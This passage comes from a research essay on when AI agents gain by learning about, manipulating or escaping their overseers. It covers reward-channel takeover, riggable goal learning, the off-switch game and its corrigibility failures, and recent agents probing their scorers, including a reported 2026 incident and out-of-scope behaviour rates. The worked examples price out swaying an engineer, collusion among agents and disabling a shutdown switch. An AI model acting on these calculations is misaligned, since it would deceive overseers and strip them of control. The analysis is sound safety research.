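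The assumption about winning games is close to a definition of "advanced". The game here is over resources, since people want energy for food and the agent wants it to defend its signal. The interviewer asked whether several agents of similar ability might keep one another in check. Cohen thinks they would have no reason to. If each would seize its own reward channel given the chance, one could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and the others would only have to keep quiet. This seems right when all the rewards can be maximal at once. If designers give one agent the goal of thwarting another, Cohen expects the balance to be unstable. He compares it to two people shooting basketballs at the same hoop from opposite sides, where stability would require the balls to collide every time, and admits that he has no real justification for this picture.

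### Does a trained agent pursue reward at all?

So far we have assumed that the agent chooses its actions to get reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. The essay covers methods that adjust a neural network directly to make rewarded actions more likely, without a learned model of the world. With these methods, reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and the network need not represent reward or have it as a goal.

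Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the agent's tendency to recognise rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Suppose the agent later learns what the button does and considers pressing it. None of its past decisions aimed at getting the button pressed, so it has no motive to press it now. An intelligent agent would also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about the button, and that the rubbish would then stay on the floor. Information about whether its reward tracks the bin or the button therefore has no value to the agent, because neither answer would change what it does.

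Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people aim to do that.

Turner accepts that AIXI, the theoretical Bayes-optimal agent, would take over its reward, but doubts that real training produces agents like AIXI. Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the most reward, but the proofs don't apply in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. This objection is weaker against the box example, where the agent doesn't have to try every action because a single test with positive expected value is enough.

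Cohen replies that part of the dispute is about words. Where others would say a program simply wants to win at chess, he says it believes that reward comes from winning at chess. In his terms, Turner is describing agents with a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis, for which the third assumption fails. Cohen finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person across a wide range of tasks without trying to. Returning to the video games, he argues that an agent that must learn its goal during play has to treat some observation as evidence about that goal, and it can interfere with that observation. A chatbot that learned what to do from hearing "perfect, that's great" could likewise try to control what its microphone picks up.

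The answer depends mainly on whether the agent uses reward as evidence about its goal or has a fixed goal that earlier rewards shaped. Cohen's argument applies to an agent that keeps learning from feedback what it should do, so it doesn't apply to Turner's rubbish collector unless further training changes the collector. The question is harder for language models because they have already been trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen their existing thoughts about reward, as Turner has since accepted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's tendency to side with its grader rose during reinforcement learning.

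An agent might also understand the test and still refuse to run it. One critic of the argument gives the example of a monk who believes that a narcotic would feel better than any meditation, but who may decline it because he expects it to change what he cares about. Holding up the paper, however, changes only a Bayesian agent's credences. Its goal is still to maximise reward, so Good's theorem applies and the information can only help it, judged by its current goal. The comparison works for agents whose feedback changes their goals as they act, since they may later use what they learn for purposes that they now reject.

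Such an agent may still interfere with its reward channel. Quintin Pope says in a note to Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of the button so that nobody could change its values in ways it didn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking rather than reward-seeking, but the trainer would still lose control of the button.

Cohen responds to the point about natural selection by arguing that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that can respond only to what happens to real organisms. Sperm banks haven't existed for long enough to shape human desires. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks before they existed, test which policies do well there and adjust accordingly. This seems a good reason to expect future methods to produce agents that follow reward more closely. It applies less to the methods Turner discusses, which have no such model.

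### Rewards the agent never sees

The test with the paper refutes the distal hypothesis only because the agent identifies its reward with the number it receives. Someone who leans on a bathroom scale and sees the number go up doesn't conclude that they have gained weight. Similarly, an agent that treated the number from the camera as a sometimes inaccurate reading would explain the 1 on the paper as a bad reading and go on caring about the box.

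In Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent never observes its reward and can estimate it only through experiments, which may reduce that reward. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips and pulls levers to control machinery inside a closed box. The agent can get some idea of what is happening from the sounds, and it can open a shutter to look inside. But opening it makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins whatever the machinery has made. The agent should therefore look occasionally, to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed to preserve the paperclips.

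The agent may be uncertain about its reward even when it can see everything. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight but doesn't know which metal is heavier. Suppose a correctly sorted ball earns 1 and a wrongly sorted one earns 0. If the robot thinks each metal is equally likely to be heavier and never weighs a ball, it expects 0.5 per step. If it uses one step to weigh a ball of each metal, it earns 0 on that step and 1 on every later one. Weighing gives a higher total discounted reward if the robot's discount factor is above 0.5.

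An agent cannot learn about some hidden rewards. Suppose one of two buttons produces reward, but the agent observes the same thing whichever it presses. It cannot find out by experiment which button is correct, even if every action is reversible. Kosoy therefore considers only rewards that depend on what the agent could observe from a given state onwards, under any course of action. A theorem shows that each such reward function corresponds to an experiment that is certain to end and whose average result equals the reward of the state where it began. Kosoy also derives a limit on regret, the reward lost compared with an agent that knew its environment from the start. The limit depends on how long the reward takes to estimate, and the proof assumes that there are no traps.

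This agent needs to experiment only to find out how much reward its present state contains and how to get more. Its designers have already fixed what counts as reward, so, unlike the agent with the camera, it doesn't have to work out whether the reward is the paperclips or the view through the window.

The designers have to choose the defining experiment well, though. If it is to open the shutter and look, a photograph of paperclips pasted to the inside of the glass earns as much reward as real paperclips. The designers can prevent this by including a check for photographs in the experiment, but a fake that no experiment could detect would still earn full reward. Kosoy suggests that an agent might estimate its reward by asking people questions. If the defining experiment is to ask someone whether things are going well, the agent earns full reward in any state where that person would say yes,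 including one where the agent has talked them into it.

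## When does learning about overseers turn into manipulating them?

An overseer is a person or system that can reward, correct or stop the agent. If the agent could talk its overseer into saying things are going well, it has a reason to find out how the overseer works, as it had with the valve and the camera. The agent may not know whether the overseer's approval depends on the outcome of its work or only on how the outcome looks. It may also not know whether the overseer has a preference before being asked or forms one while answering.

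### The overseer as part of the graph

Suppose an engineer reads a daily report on the plant and then approves or disapproves of the agent's work. Her approval may depend on the output itself if she also inspects the plant, but otherwise it depends on the report. As with the box and the camera, the agent can tell which graph is right only if the report doesn't match the output.

The agent could test whether approval depends on appearances by sending a glowing report after a bad day, or a report without figures after a good one. Either test would be informative, but an agent that wants approval has a reason to choose the glowing report, because it earns approval if approval does depend on appearances. The glowing report would also deceive the engineer, whatever the agent learned from it.

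The engineer's stated preferences raise a similar problem. In one graph, she wants something before the agent speaks to her, and her preference causes her answer. In another, the wording of the question shapes what she wants. If the agent always asks in the same words, its records fit both graphs. It could find out whether wording matters by varying it at random, but it would also learn which wording produces which answer, and so how to influence her.

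### Asking, probing and swaying

An agent can learn about an overseer by asking questions and treating the answers as evidence. It can also probe, which means doing something to learn from the overseer's reaction. Swaying means acting to change what the overseer wants, believes or will say.

The agent may not be able to learn the overseer's goal just by watching her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if an action is best under two different goals, seeing a person take it can't make an observer certain of either goal, even if the person never makes mistakes. Suppose the engineer wants either less noise or lower power use, and the agent thinks both equally likely. If switching off the old compressor is the only best action under both goals, the agent's credence in each goal stays at 1/2 after seeing her do it. If switching off a heater would save just as much power, and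 she chooses at random between equally good actions, the agent's credence in the noise goal rises to 2/3. The agent needs a situation in which the two goals have different best actions, and it may have to create one.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, designed self-driving cars that do this. A car that wants to know whether another driver is attentive nudges into the driver's lane, inches into an intersection or brakes slightly in front of them. An attentive driver reacts and a distracted one may not. The car chooses its actions to maximise

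expected information gain + λ · (ordinary driving reward)

where λ sets how much weight driving well gets, including avoiding collisions. In simulations of all three manoeuvres, the probing car ended up with more accurate beliefs about the driver than a car that only watched, which sometimes took distracted drivers for attentive ones.

Nudging is a fairly harmless probe with respect to the driver's goals, but braking in front of someone who is looking at a phone is physically risky. In a later paper, Pavone and co-authors call the method promising but object that it doesn't account for safety constraints when selecting probes. The driving reward only partly addresses this objection, because a large enough expected information gain can outweigh the reward.

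The method also assumes that the driver's internal state stays the same throughout the interaction, so it can't represent a driver who becomes alert, or angry, because of the nudge. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) makes the same assumption and suggests relaxing it in future work. The assumption is harder to defend for vehicles that talk to their drivers. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that a vehicle that explains its manoeuvres and adapts to the response helps shape the behaviour it observes.

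Probing and swaying can rely on the same predictions about how people react. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, also published by Sadigh and colleagues in 2016, describes a car that blocks two lanes to get a driver to move into a third. As in probing, the car predicts the driver's reaction, but it chooses its action to produce a particular reaction rather than an informative one. This is a mild form of swaying because it changes what the driver does but not where the driver wants to go.

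The agent's motive is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a probe is harmless. A better criterion is whether the probe changes the variable it was supposed to measure. If the agent tests which goal the engineer prefers and the test changes her preference, the agent has swayed her, even if it was only curious.

An assistant that fully shares a person's goals can still have reasons to control what the person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study assistance games in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In these games, a person and an assistant have the same reward function, but only the person knows it. They prove that if the person picks whatever gives the best immediate result, the assistant may do best by hiding information to find out what she prefers.

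For example, suppose an engineer must choose between two pumps, and today's readings show that pump 1 is both faster and cleaner. She would choose pump 1 whether she cared about speed or cleanliness. If the assistant hides today's cleanliness reading, she will choose pump 1 if she cares about speed and pump 2, which is usually cleaner, if she cares about cleanliness. Her choice then reveals her preference, but she may get a worse pump for the day. Emmons and colleagues show that this motive for hiding information disappears if the person plays optimally or can tell the assistant what she wants. They call the behaviour interference rather than deception because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs, though this doesn't protect an engineer who takes her screen at face value.

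### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a formal test of whether an agent can steer what it learns about its own goal. They consider agents that learn a goal and pursue it at the same time. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible goal R after each complete history *h*. Each goal is a reward function, so we can average the goals the agent might conclude, weighted by their probabilities:

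e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h) · R

Before acting, the agent can calculate the average conclusion it should expect under a policy π:

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · e(h)

where ξ is the agent's mixture over candidate environments. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the history onwards, this sum is the same for every policy. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can push its expected conclusion towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. With only two goals, A and B, the process is riggable exactly when the agent's policy can change the probability of concluding A.

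A stricter condition is that the process be uninfluenceable. This requires a rule η that gives the probability of each goal in each environment ν, such that

P(R | h) = Σ_ν η(R | ν) · w(ν | h)

where w(ν | h) is the agent's credence in ν after history *h*. The agent is then doing ordinary Bayesian learning about a fact that its actions can't change. It can still choose which evidence to collect. But under Bayes' rule, the credence it expects to hold later always equals the credence it holds now, so every uninfluenceable process is unriggable.

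In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and as a doctor 1. If the parents always agree, and each answer is equally likely, the learning process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

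Now suppose each parent independently says "banker" or "doctor" with probability 1/2 each. The process is unriggable, since the chance of hearing "banker" is the same whichever parent the child asks, but it is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal is certain to be banking if the child asks the mother and medicine if the child asks the father. No rule η can assign both goals probability 1 in that world, so the child isn't learning a fact about that world.

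Agents can exploit this gap. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding its side. By default it is rewarded if its own side wins, but before the flip it can reverse this and be rewarded if the other side wins. Whether or not it does, "White should win" and "Black should win" are each the conclusion half the time, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

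They also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, with the same average conclusion after every history. Two processes with the same average conclusions produce the same optimal behaviour, so some uninfluenceable process must lead the chess agent to reverse its goal too. A process that learns a fixed fact is therefore safe only if it's the fact that the designers had in mind. The uninfluenceable process matches the chess agent's behaviour by using strange goals. For the child with independent parents, the construction needs a world where the correct goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

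An agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every goal it might settle on. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the goals makes the agent choose such a policy. Suppose the child knows the parents will disagree, and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her is then worse under both goals, but the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

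In simulations on a small grid, where each move reduced the reward by 0.1, an agent that already knew its mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting the banker's money. It earned 9.5, but would have earned 9.9 by going straight to the money. When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking either. Without an answer, its learning process kept the two goals at equal weight, so it took the money and valued the result at 4.9, although the result was worth −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

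Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want to correct an agent's goal as they go may therefore give it a reason to influence the corrections.

### When an attempt to sway pays

The paper assumes the agent knows the causal graph. An agent unsure of the graph may not know whether it can influence its overseer's answers.

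Suppose that the engineer will name goal A or goal B with equal chance, and the agent will adopt whichever she names. A is worth 10 to the agent and B is worth 1. An honest question is therefore worth 5.5. The agent could instead try to sway her towards A, at a cost of 1. If her answer is open to influence, she will name A. If it isn't, the attempt has no effect. With credence *q* that influence works, swaying is worth

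q · 10 + (1 − q) · 5.5 − 1

which is more than 5.5 if *q* is above 1/4.5, or about 22%.

The attempt raises the probability of A from 1/2 to (1 + *q*)/2, so the process is riggable for any *q* above zero. But the agent may still have no reason to rig it. An agent with a 10% credence in influence could steer its expected conclusion, but would lose 0.55 on average by trying.

The same agent would have a reason to study the engineer. If it could learn from old transcripts whether influence works, without lowering its payoff, there would be a 10% chance that it then sways her and gains 4.5 − 1 = 3.5. Reading the transcripts would therefore raise its expected payoff by 0.35. An honest assistant might read them too, to learn how to avoid leading questions, so someone who saw only the reading couldn't tell the two apart.

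A longer relationship makes experiments on the engineer more attractive. Suppose the agent faces ten such choices in a row, and the first attempt reveals whether influence works. If it does, the agent sways her every time and gains 35. If it doesn't, the agent loses 1 and asks honestly from then on. The first attempt pays if

35q > 1 − q

which means *q* above 1/36, or about 2.8%.

In practice, a single answer might not show whether influence works, because the engineer could have named A anyway. If the agent has only her answers to go by, it should keep trying to influence her until she names B, which proves that influence doesn't work. If she can't be influenced, the agent loses about 2 on average over ten choices by doing this.

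| Number of choices | First attempt reveals whether influence works | Agent learns only from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 100 | 0.28% | 0.57% |

The overseer can raise these thresholds by reacting to failed attempts. If the first attempt reveals the truth and a failure lowers the agent's payoff by 5 because the engineer notices and trusts the agent less, the threshold for ten choices rises from 2.8% to 12.5%. The agent will still make the attempt if it is confident enough that she won't notice.

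All this depends on the agent adopting whatever goal the engineer names. Suppose its goal is instead the preference she held before the conversation, and acting on the wrong goal gives no reward. An honest question is again worth 5.5. If the agent successfully influences her, she names A regardless of what she wanted, so the agent learns nothing from her answer. Acting on A is then worth 5, or 4 after subtracting 1 for the attempt. This agent has a reason to avoid influencing her, which makes uninfluenceable learning an attractive remedy. But if she had no preference beforehand, the designers must decide what the agent should count as her goal, such as how she would have answered a neutral question.

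### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

So far, uncertainty about the overseer has given the agent reasons to interfere, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that uncertainty about what people want can give it a reason not to. In the game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure how useful a planned action would be to her. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or tell her the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it proceed or switches it off.

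Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. A rational person who knows the true value will let only the good action go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep its off switch working. In general, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. As in Good's theorem, this is because the person's decision gives the robot free information about whether the action is worth taking.

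The robot must treat her decision as evidence. If it believes that she presses the switch at random half the time, waiting is worth only half of 4, so it would rather bypass her. Suppose instead that she tries to judge the action and is right with probability *r*, and that the robot's credence that the action is good is *p*, which is at least 1/2. With equal stakes of 10 on both sides, waiting is worth 10(r + p − 1) and acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1), so the robot waits only if *r* is greater than *p*. A robot that is 70% sure that the action is good will defer to someone who is right 90% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure won't.

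A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn that designers can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't identify useful actions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

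The result is weaker for an agent that can experiment, because it has another way to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective in their model, and that with other sources the robot might disable the switch, learn more and then decide. Suppose *p* is 0.7 and the person is right 90% of the time, so waiting is worth 6. A test of the robot's own that is right 95% of the time would be worth 6.5. If the person might switch the robot off before the test is finished, the robot has a reason to disable the switch first.

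The game also assumes that the person's utility is fixed before the robot moves. The robot gains nothing by changing her mind about a bad action, because the action would still be bad. This assumption doesn't hold for the agent that adopts whichever goal the engineer names, so the theorem doesn't show that it has a reason not to manipulate her.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) replies that the incentive to accept correction can disappear when the robot has a wrong model of what the person might want. In the paper's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct, and the robot has the correct probabilities. But in one case in ten, a sign error in the robot's program makes it believe that the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

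The faulty robot still treats orders as evidence. An order to shut down may change its credences about whether the action is worth 2 or 54, but shutting down is worth 0, so it carries on regardless. In 5% of all cases, the error coincides with a harmful action and the person loses 50. Her average loss from these cases is 2.5, more than the 2 she could gain at best, so she expects to lose overall whatever orders she gives. Every possibility the robot considers favours disobedience. The dawn-ritual tribe was in a similar position, because the truth wasn't among the hypotheses it took seriously.

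If the designers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person's expected gain is 0.9. But the problem returns if the faulty robot can reach its objective by a route that gives her no chance to press the button. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors.

Checking the robot's model before trusting it may not be enough either. Under one proposal, the robot obeys every order for a trial period, then defers permanently if its model predicted the orders badly. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish two actions, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it tries to do either. The person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot's model appears to predict every order correctly. After the trial, the robot performs the bad action indefinitely. If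 the good action is shutting down, the robot never shuts down. The mistake is in how the robot divides the world into variables, so learning more about the causal links between them wouldn't correct it.

Carey convincingly counters the claim that uncertainty about goals is enough to make an agent accept correction. But he doesn't show that such errors are common, and a robot with a wide enough range of hypotheses would still respond as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues predict. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly says that the result degrades if the person is irrational or the agent overconfident.

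Even a correct model may not be enough if the robot and the person see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies this case. Suppose a warning light is on, and plans carried out under a warning are worth −10 in 60% of cases and 10 in the rest. A rational person who sees only the light will switch the robot off. If the robot can see that the light is broken and the plan is good, bypassing her is worth 10 and waiting is worth 0. They could solve this by sharing everything they know, but the paper finds that limited communication can make the robot defer less often than no communication.

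*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that a small set of utilities can guarantee that an agent accepts correction in an adapted version of this game. It counts the switch as functional if waiting and then receiving an "off" reply would lead to shutdown. An agent that is unsure of causal structure may not know which of its actions would keep the switch functional. It could test the switch to find out, but the test might break it.

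## Do present AI systems experiment in order to learn how they are judged?

The agents discussed so far are theoretical, and we could write down their credences and rewards. Nobody can do this for a present AI system, such as a language model that plays games or writes code, so we have to infer from its behaviour why it runs a test. There are three separate questions: whether such systems can design informative interventions, whether they probe whatever evaluates them, and whether they do so because the information is valuable to them. A system could be very good at designing experiments and never probe its evaluator. There is much more evidence about whether these systems can experiment than about why they do.

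### Learning an unfamiliar world by acting on it

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage test of ability called WorldTest. The system first acts in an unfamiliar environment without reward, and it can restart the environment any number of times and decide when to stop. It then gets a task that it can do reliably only if it has learned how the environment works.

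The AutumnBench benchmark applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and the game Nim. Each world has three tasks, making 129 in all. The player must fill in the hidden part of a recording, notice when one of the rules changes, or plan actions that produce a target arrangement.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. People did better than the models in every environment and on every type of task. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of twenty attempts, while each model had one attempt.

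People and the models also explored differently. By restarting, a player can return to the same state and change a single action, which is as close to a controlled experiment as a grid world allows. People restarted at least once in every environment, but Claude never restarted in 31 of the 43. After a restart, people also repeated much more of their earlier sequence than the models did. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were testing hypotheses, but acknowledge that they found only an association. The models also tended to keep relying on a rule after seeing evidence against it.

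Those models date from 2025, and newer ones do far better on a similar test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced turn-based puzzle games with no instructions or stated objective, so the player has to act to discover how each game works and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

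That score comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game, and this one carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Another harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. With that harness, Astra scored 99.9% and, in a run at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a newer result from December, when GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness of this second kind.

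Poor memory probably explains part of the earlier failure, since an agent can run a good experiment and then lose the result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 models improved once they could retain their reasoning and condense older material. But memory settings don't explain the whole rise. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the same Standard harness on which Astra scored 62.7%.

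ARC Prize stresses that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, so trying an action once in a given state is enough to show what it does there, as with the noiseless valve. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model repeats a noisy experiment the right number of times, or avoids experiments that are too dangerous to run.

### Where the experiments go wrong

Tests of causal learning show the faults more precisely. Many use a machine from developmental psychology that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an "OR" rule any blicket turns it on, and under an "AND" rule all the blickets must be on it together. The arrows in the causal graph run from the blickets to the machine under both rules, so someone who knows which objects are blickets may still be unsure of the equation.

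Suppose the player tests object 1 by itself and the machine stays off. The player can then rule out every "OR" hypothesis in which object 1 is a blicket, but only the one "AND" hypothesis in which it is the sole blicket. A player who tests objects one at a time will therefore learn quickly under "OR" but hardly at all under "AND".

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models did systematically worse with "AND" rules. In a task with eight objects and two possible rules, which together gave 512 hypotheses, some models at times explored less efficiently than a program that acted at random. A program that always took the action with the highest expected information gain solved every case. Most models still made mistakes with "AND" rules when the researchers gave them the data from that program, so poor exploration wasn't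 the only problem.

A year later, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, ran a version with four objects and an invented word, "nexiom", to make the task less recognisable. The table gives the share of players that identified both the objects and the rule, for adults who chose their own tests and for six models.

| Player | "AND" rule | "OR" rule |
|---|---|---|
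| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4% | 46% |

The weakness with "AND" rules remains, but it has almost disappeared in GPT-5. When GPT-5 solved an "AND" problem, it used about 10 tests, slightly fewer than adults who solved one, though the best six people needed only 8.5.

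With more variables, models can make good predictions from a wrong graph. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents predict the frequency of one crystal after studying another that followed the same hidden equations. Each problem had a new causal model, so the agents couldn't recall the answer from training. An agent could change a property's base value, but unlike in Pearl's interventions, the arrows into that property stayed in place.

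On six-variable problems, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from records alone, but its graphs were poor. They scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 means the agent found every arrow and added no false ones. When GPT-5.2 could also intervene, its graphs scored 0.80, but its predictions were right only 80% of the time.

The agents also stopped too early. On problems with four or five variables, both successful and failed runs left about half of the allowed interventions unused. Failed runs typically ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Adding one step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against those data raised accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. An agent that weighed the value of information properly would not have needed this step, so the result is evidence against Cohen and colleagues' assumption of rational learning for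 these models, though perhaps not for stronger ones.

### From the game to the scorer

Every ARC-AGI-3 player has to learn how it is judged, since nobody tells it what counts as winning. A player that moves a block onto a green square to see whether the level ends is playing as the designers intended. None of the tests above measures whether a system probes its evaluator, which means trying to learn more about the process that produces the score than the task calls for.

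There is evidence from outside the laboratory that present AI systems experiment to learn how they are judged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by staff of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, concludes that OpenAI agents in a July 2026 security incident seemed mainly motivated by understanding how a scorer worked.

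A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI has since built an evaluation of whether a model will go beyond its authorised scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0% for Astra. ARC Prize also saw no sign of Astra trying to break out when it could run its own code during the games. These results are encouraging, but the first is the developer's own, and both concern breaking limits. A model could respect every limit and still study its scorer by permitted means, for example by varying its answers and seeing how its marks change.

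### Information, habit or imitation

A system might probe its scorer because it expects the answer to be useful. It might also do so because training rewarded similar behaviour, whether or not the answer is useful now. Or it might be repeating a pattern from human writing, which has many examples of people probing for information, such as hackers, detectives and pupils trying to work out what an examiner wants.

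The value of information makes predictions that researchers could check. Suppose an agent has *n* tasks with the same scorer and expects to earn *s* on each by honest work. It has a credence *q* that the scorer has a flaw which would give it full marks of 1 once it understood the flaw, and finding out costs *c* in total. If the agent cares only about its marks, it should investigate when

n · q · (1 − s) > c

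With *q* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.1, investigating is worthwhile if honest work earns 0.5 and there are more than four tasks. The threshold rises to twenty tasks if honest work earns 0.9, and falls to two if the tasks are impossible. Investigating is never worthwhile for an agent that can already earn full marks honestly.

Researchers could therefore vary the number of tasks, their difficulty and how much the agent gives up by looking, and see whether probing rises and falls as the formula predicts. They could also tell the agent in advance how the scorer works, or make its answer final before it can look. Probing that continued under these conditions would suggest a habit. For example, a coding model that often earned reward after reading test files might keep reading them even when it knows that a person will grade the program only on style.

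This comparison may not distinguish habit from deliberate calculation, because training on many tasks of varying length and difficulty could produce a habit of probing only when probing is useful. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a kind of scorer unlike any used in training. The difference matters in practice because a system that calculates the value of information could find new things to probe that a habit would not lead it to.

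*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that people choose interventions that reveal an abstract rule rather than those that help most with the immediate task. Researchers could use the blicket machine for another experiment, in which a model runs one test to learn either whether object 3 is a blicket or whether the machine follows an "AND" or "OR" rule. If the model will only be asked about object 3, it should test object 3. If it will face many new objects, learning the rule is probably worth more. A model that changed its choice to suit the upcoming questions would be choosing information based on how it could use it.

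The errors models make are some evidence that they imitate people. GX-Chen and colleagues found that most models, like adults in earlier studies but unlike four-year-olds, favoured "OR" even when the evidence pointed to "AND". They suggest that the models absorbed this bias from text written mostly by adults.

But the resemblance is limited. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* tested more than twenty models on graphs in which two causes share an effect, such as a burglar and an earthquake that can each set off an alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake should become less confident that there was a burglar. People tend to lower their confidence too little, but most of the models did not make this mistake. GPT-5's results with "AND" rules also show that a model can largely avoid a common human bias, even though it presumably also learned from human text.

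Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would help more. If the model probes just as often before reinforcement learning, the probing more likely comes from imitation. If probing increases during training, as a model's tendency to side with its grader did in a study by Højmark and colleagues, that suggests reinforcement contributes to it. The increase wouldn't show whether training strengthened a habit or taught the model to reason about the value of the information.

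Deliberate information-seeking seems the most natural explanation for the July incident, because knowing how a scorer works is useful mainly for choosing what to do next. But a habit of investigating obstacles could produce the same behavior, and a single incident doesn't provide the comparisons needed to rule that out. Both explanations can also be true, since a model might learn from human text how people investigate, and training might then reinforce this behavior when it succeeds.

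### What a stated reason can show

A model's actions alone are not enough to establish its motive, but many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the transcript may suggest one. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, note that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. They recorded people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3 and compared the recordings with published records of language models.

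In the models' successful games, 57.1% of actions pursued a goal, 11.9% gathered information and 30.5% did both. For people the figures were 47.2%, 9.1% and 28.4%. When people sought information, they often tried something to see what would happen, whereas models rarely explored without a hypothesis.

These figures are weaker evidence of motive than they look. GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the purposes, partly from the players' own words. A researcher who reviewed 30 of its labels agreed with all of them, but this shows only that the labels fit the record. Some of the models also ran in harnesses that included instructions on how to explore, so their curiosity came at least partly from the harness. *OPINE-World* (2026), for example, has an explicit mechanism for investigating rules the agent hasn't yet worked out, whether or not those rules lie on a path to reward.

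A model that states a reason shows that it can represent that reason. If it writes "I need to know how this is scored", that is evidence that it has the idea of a scorer and connects it with the task. The evidence is stronger if the model also writes what it will do after each possible result, and then does it.

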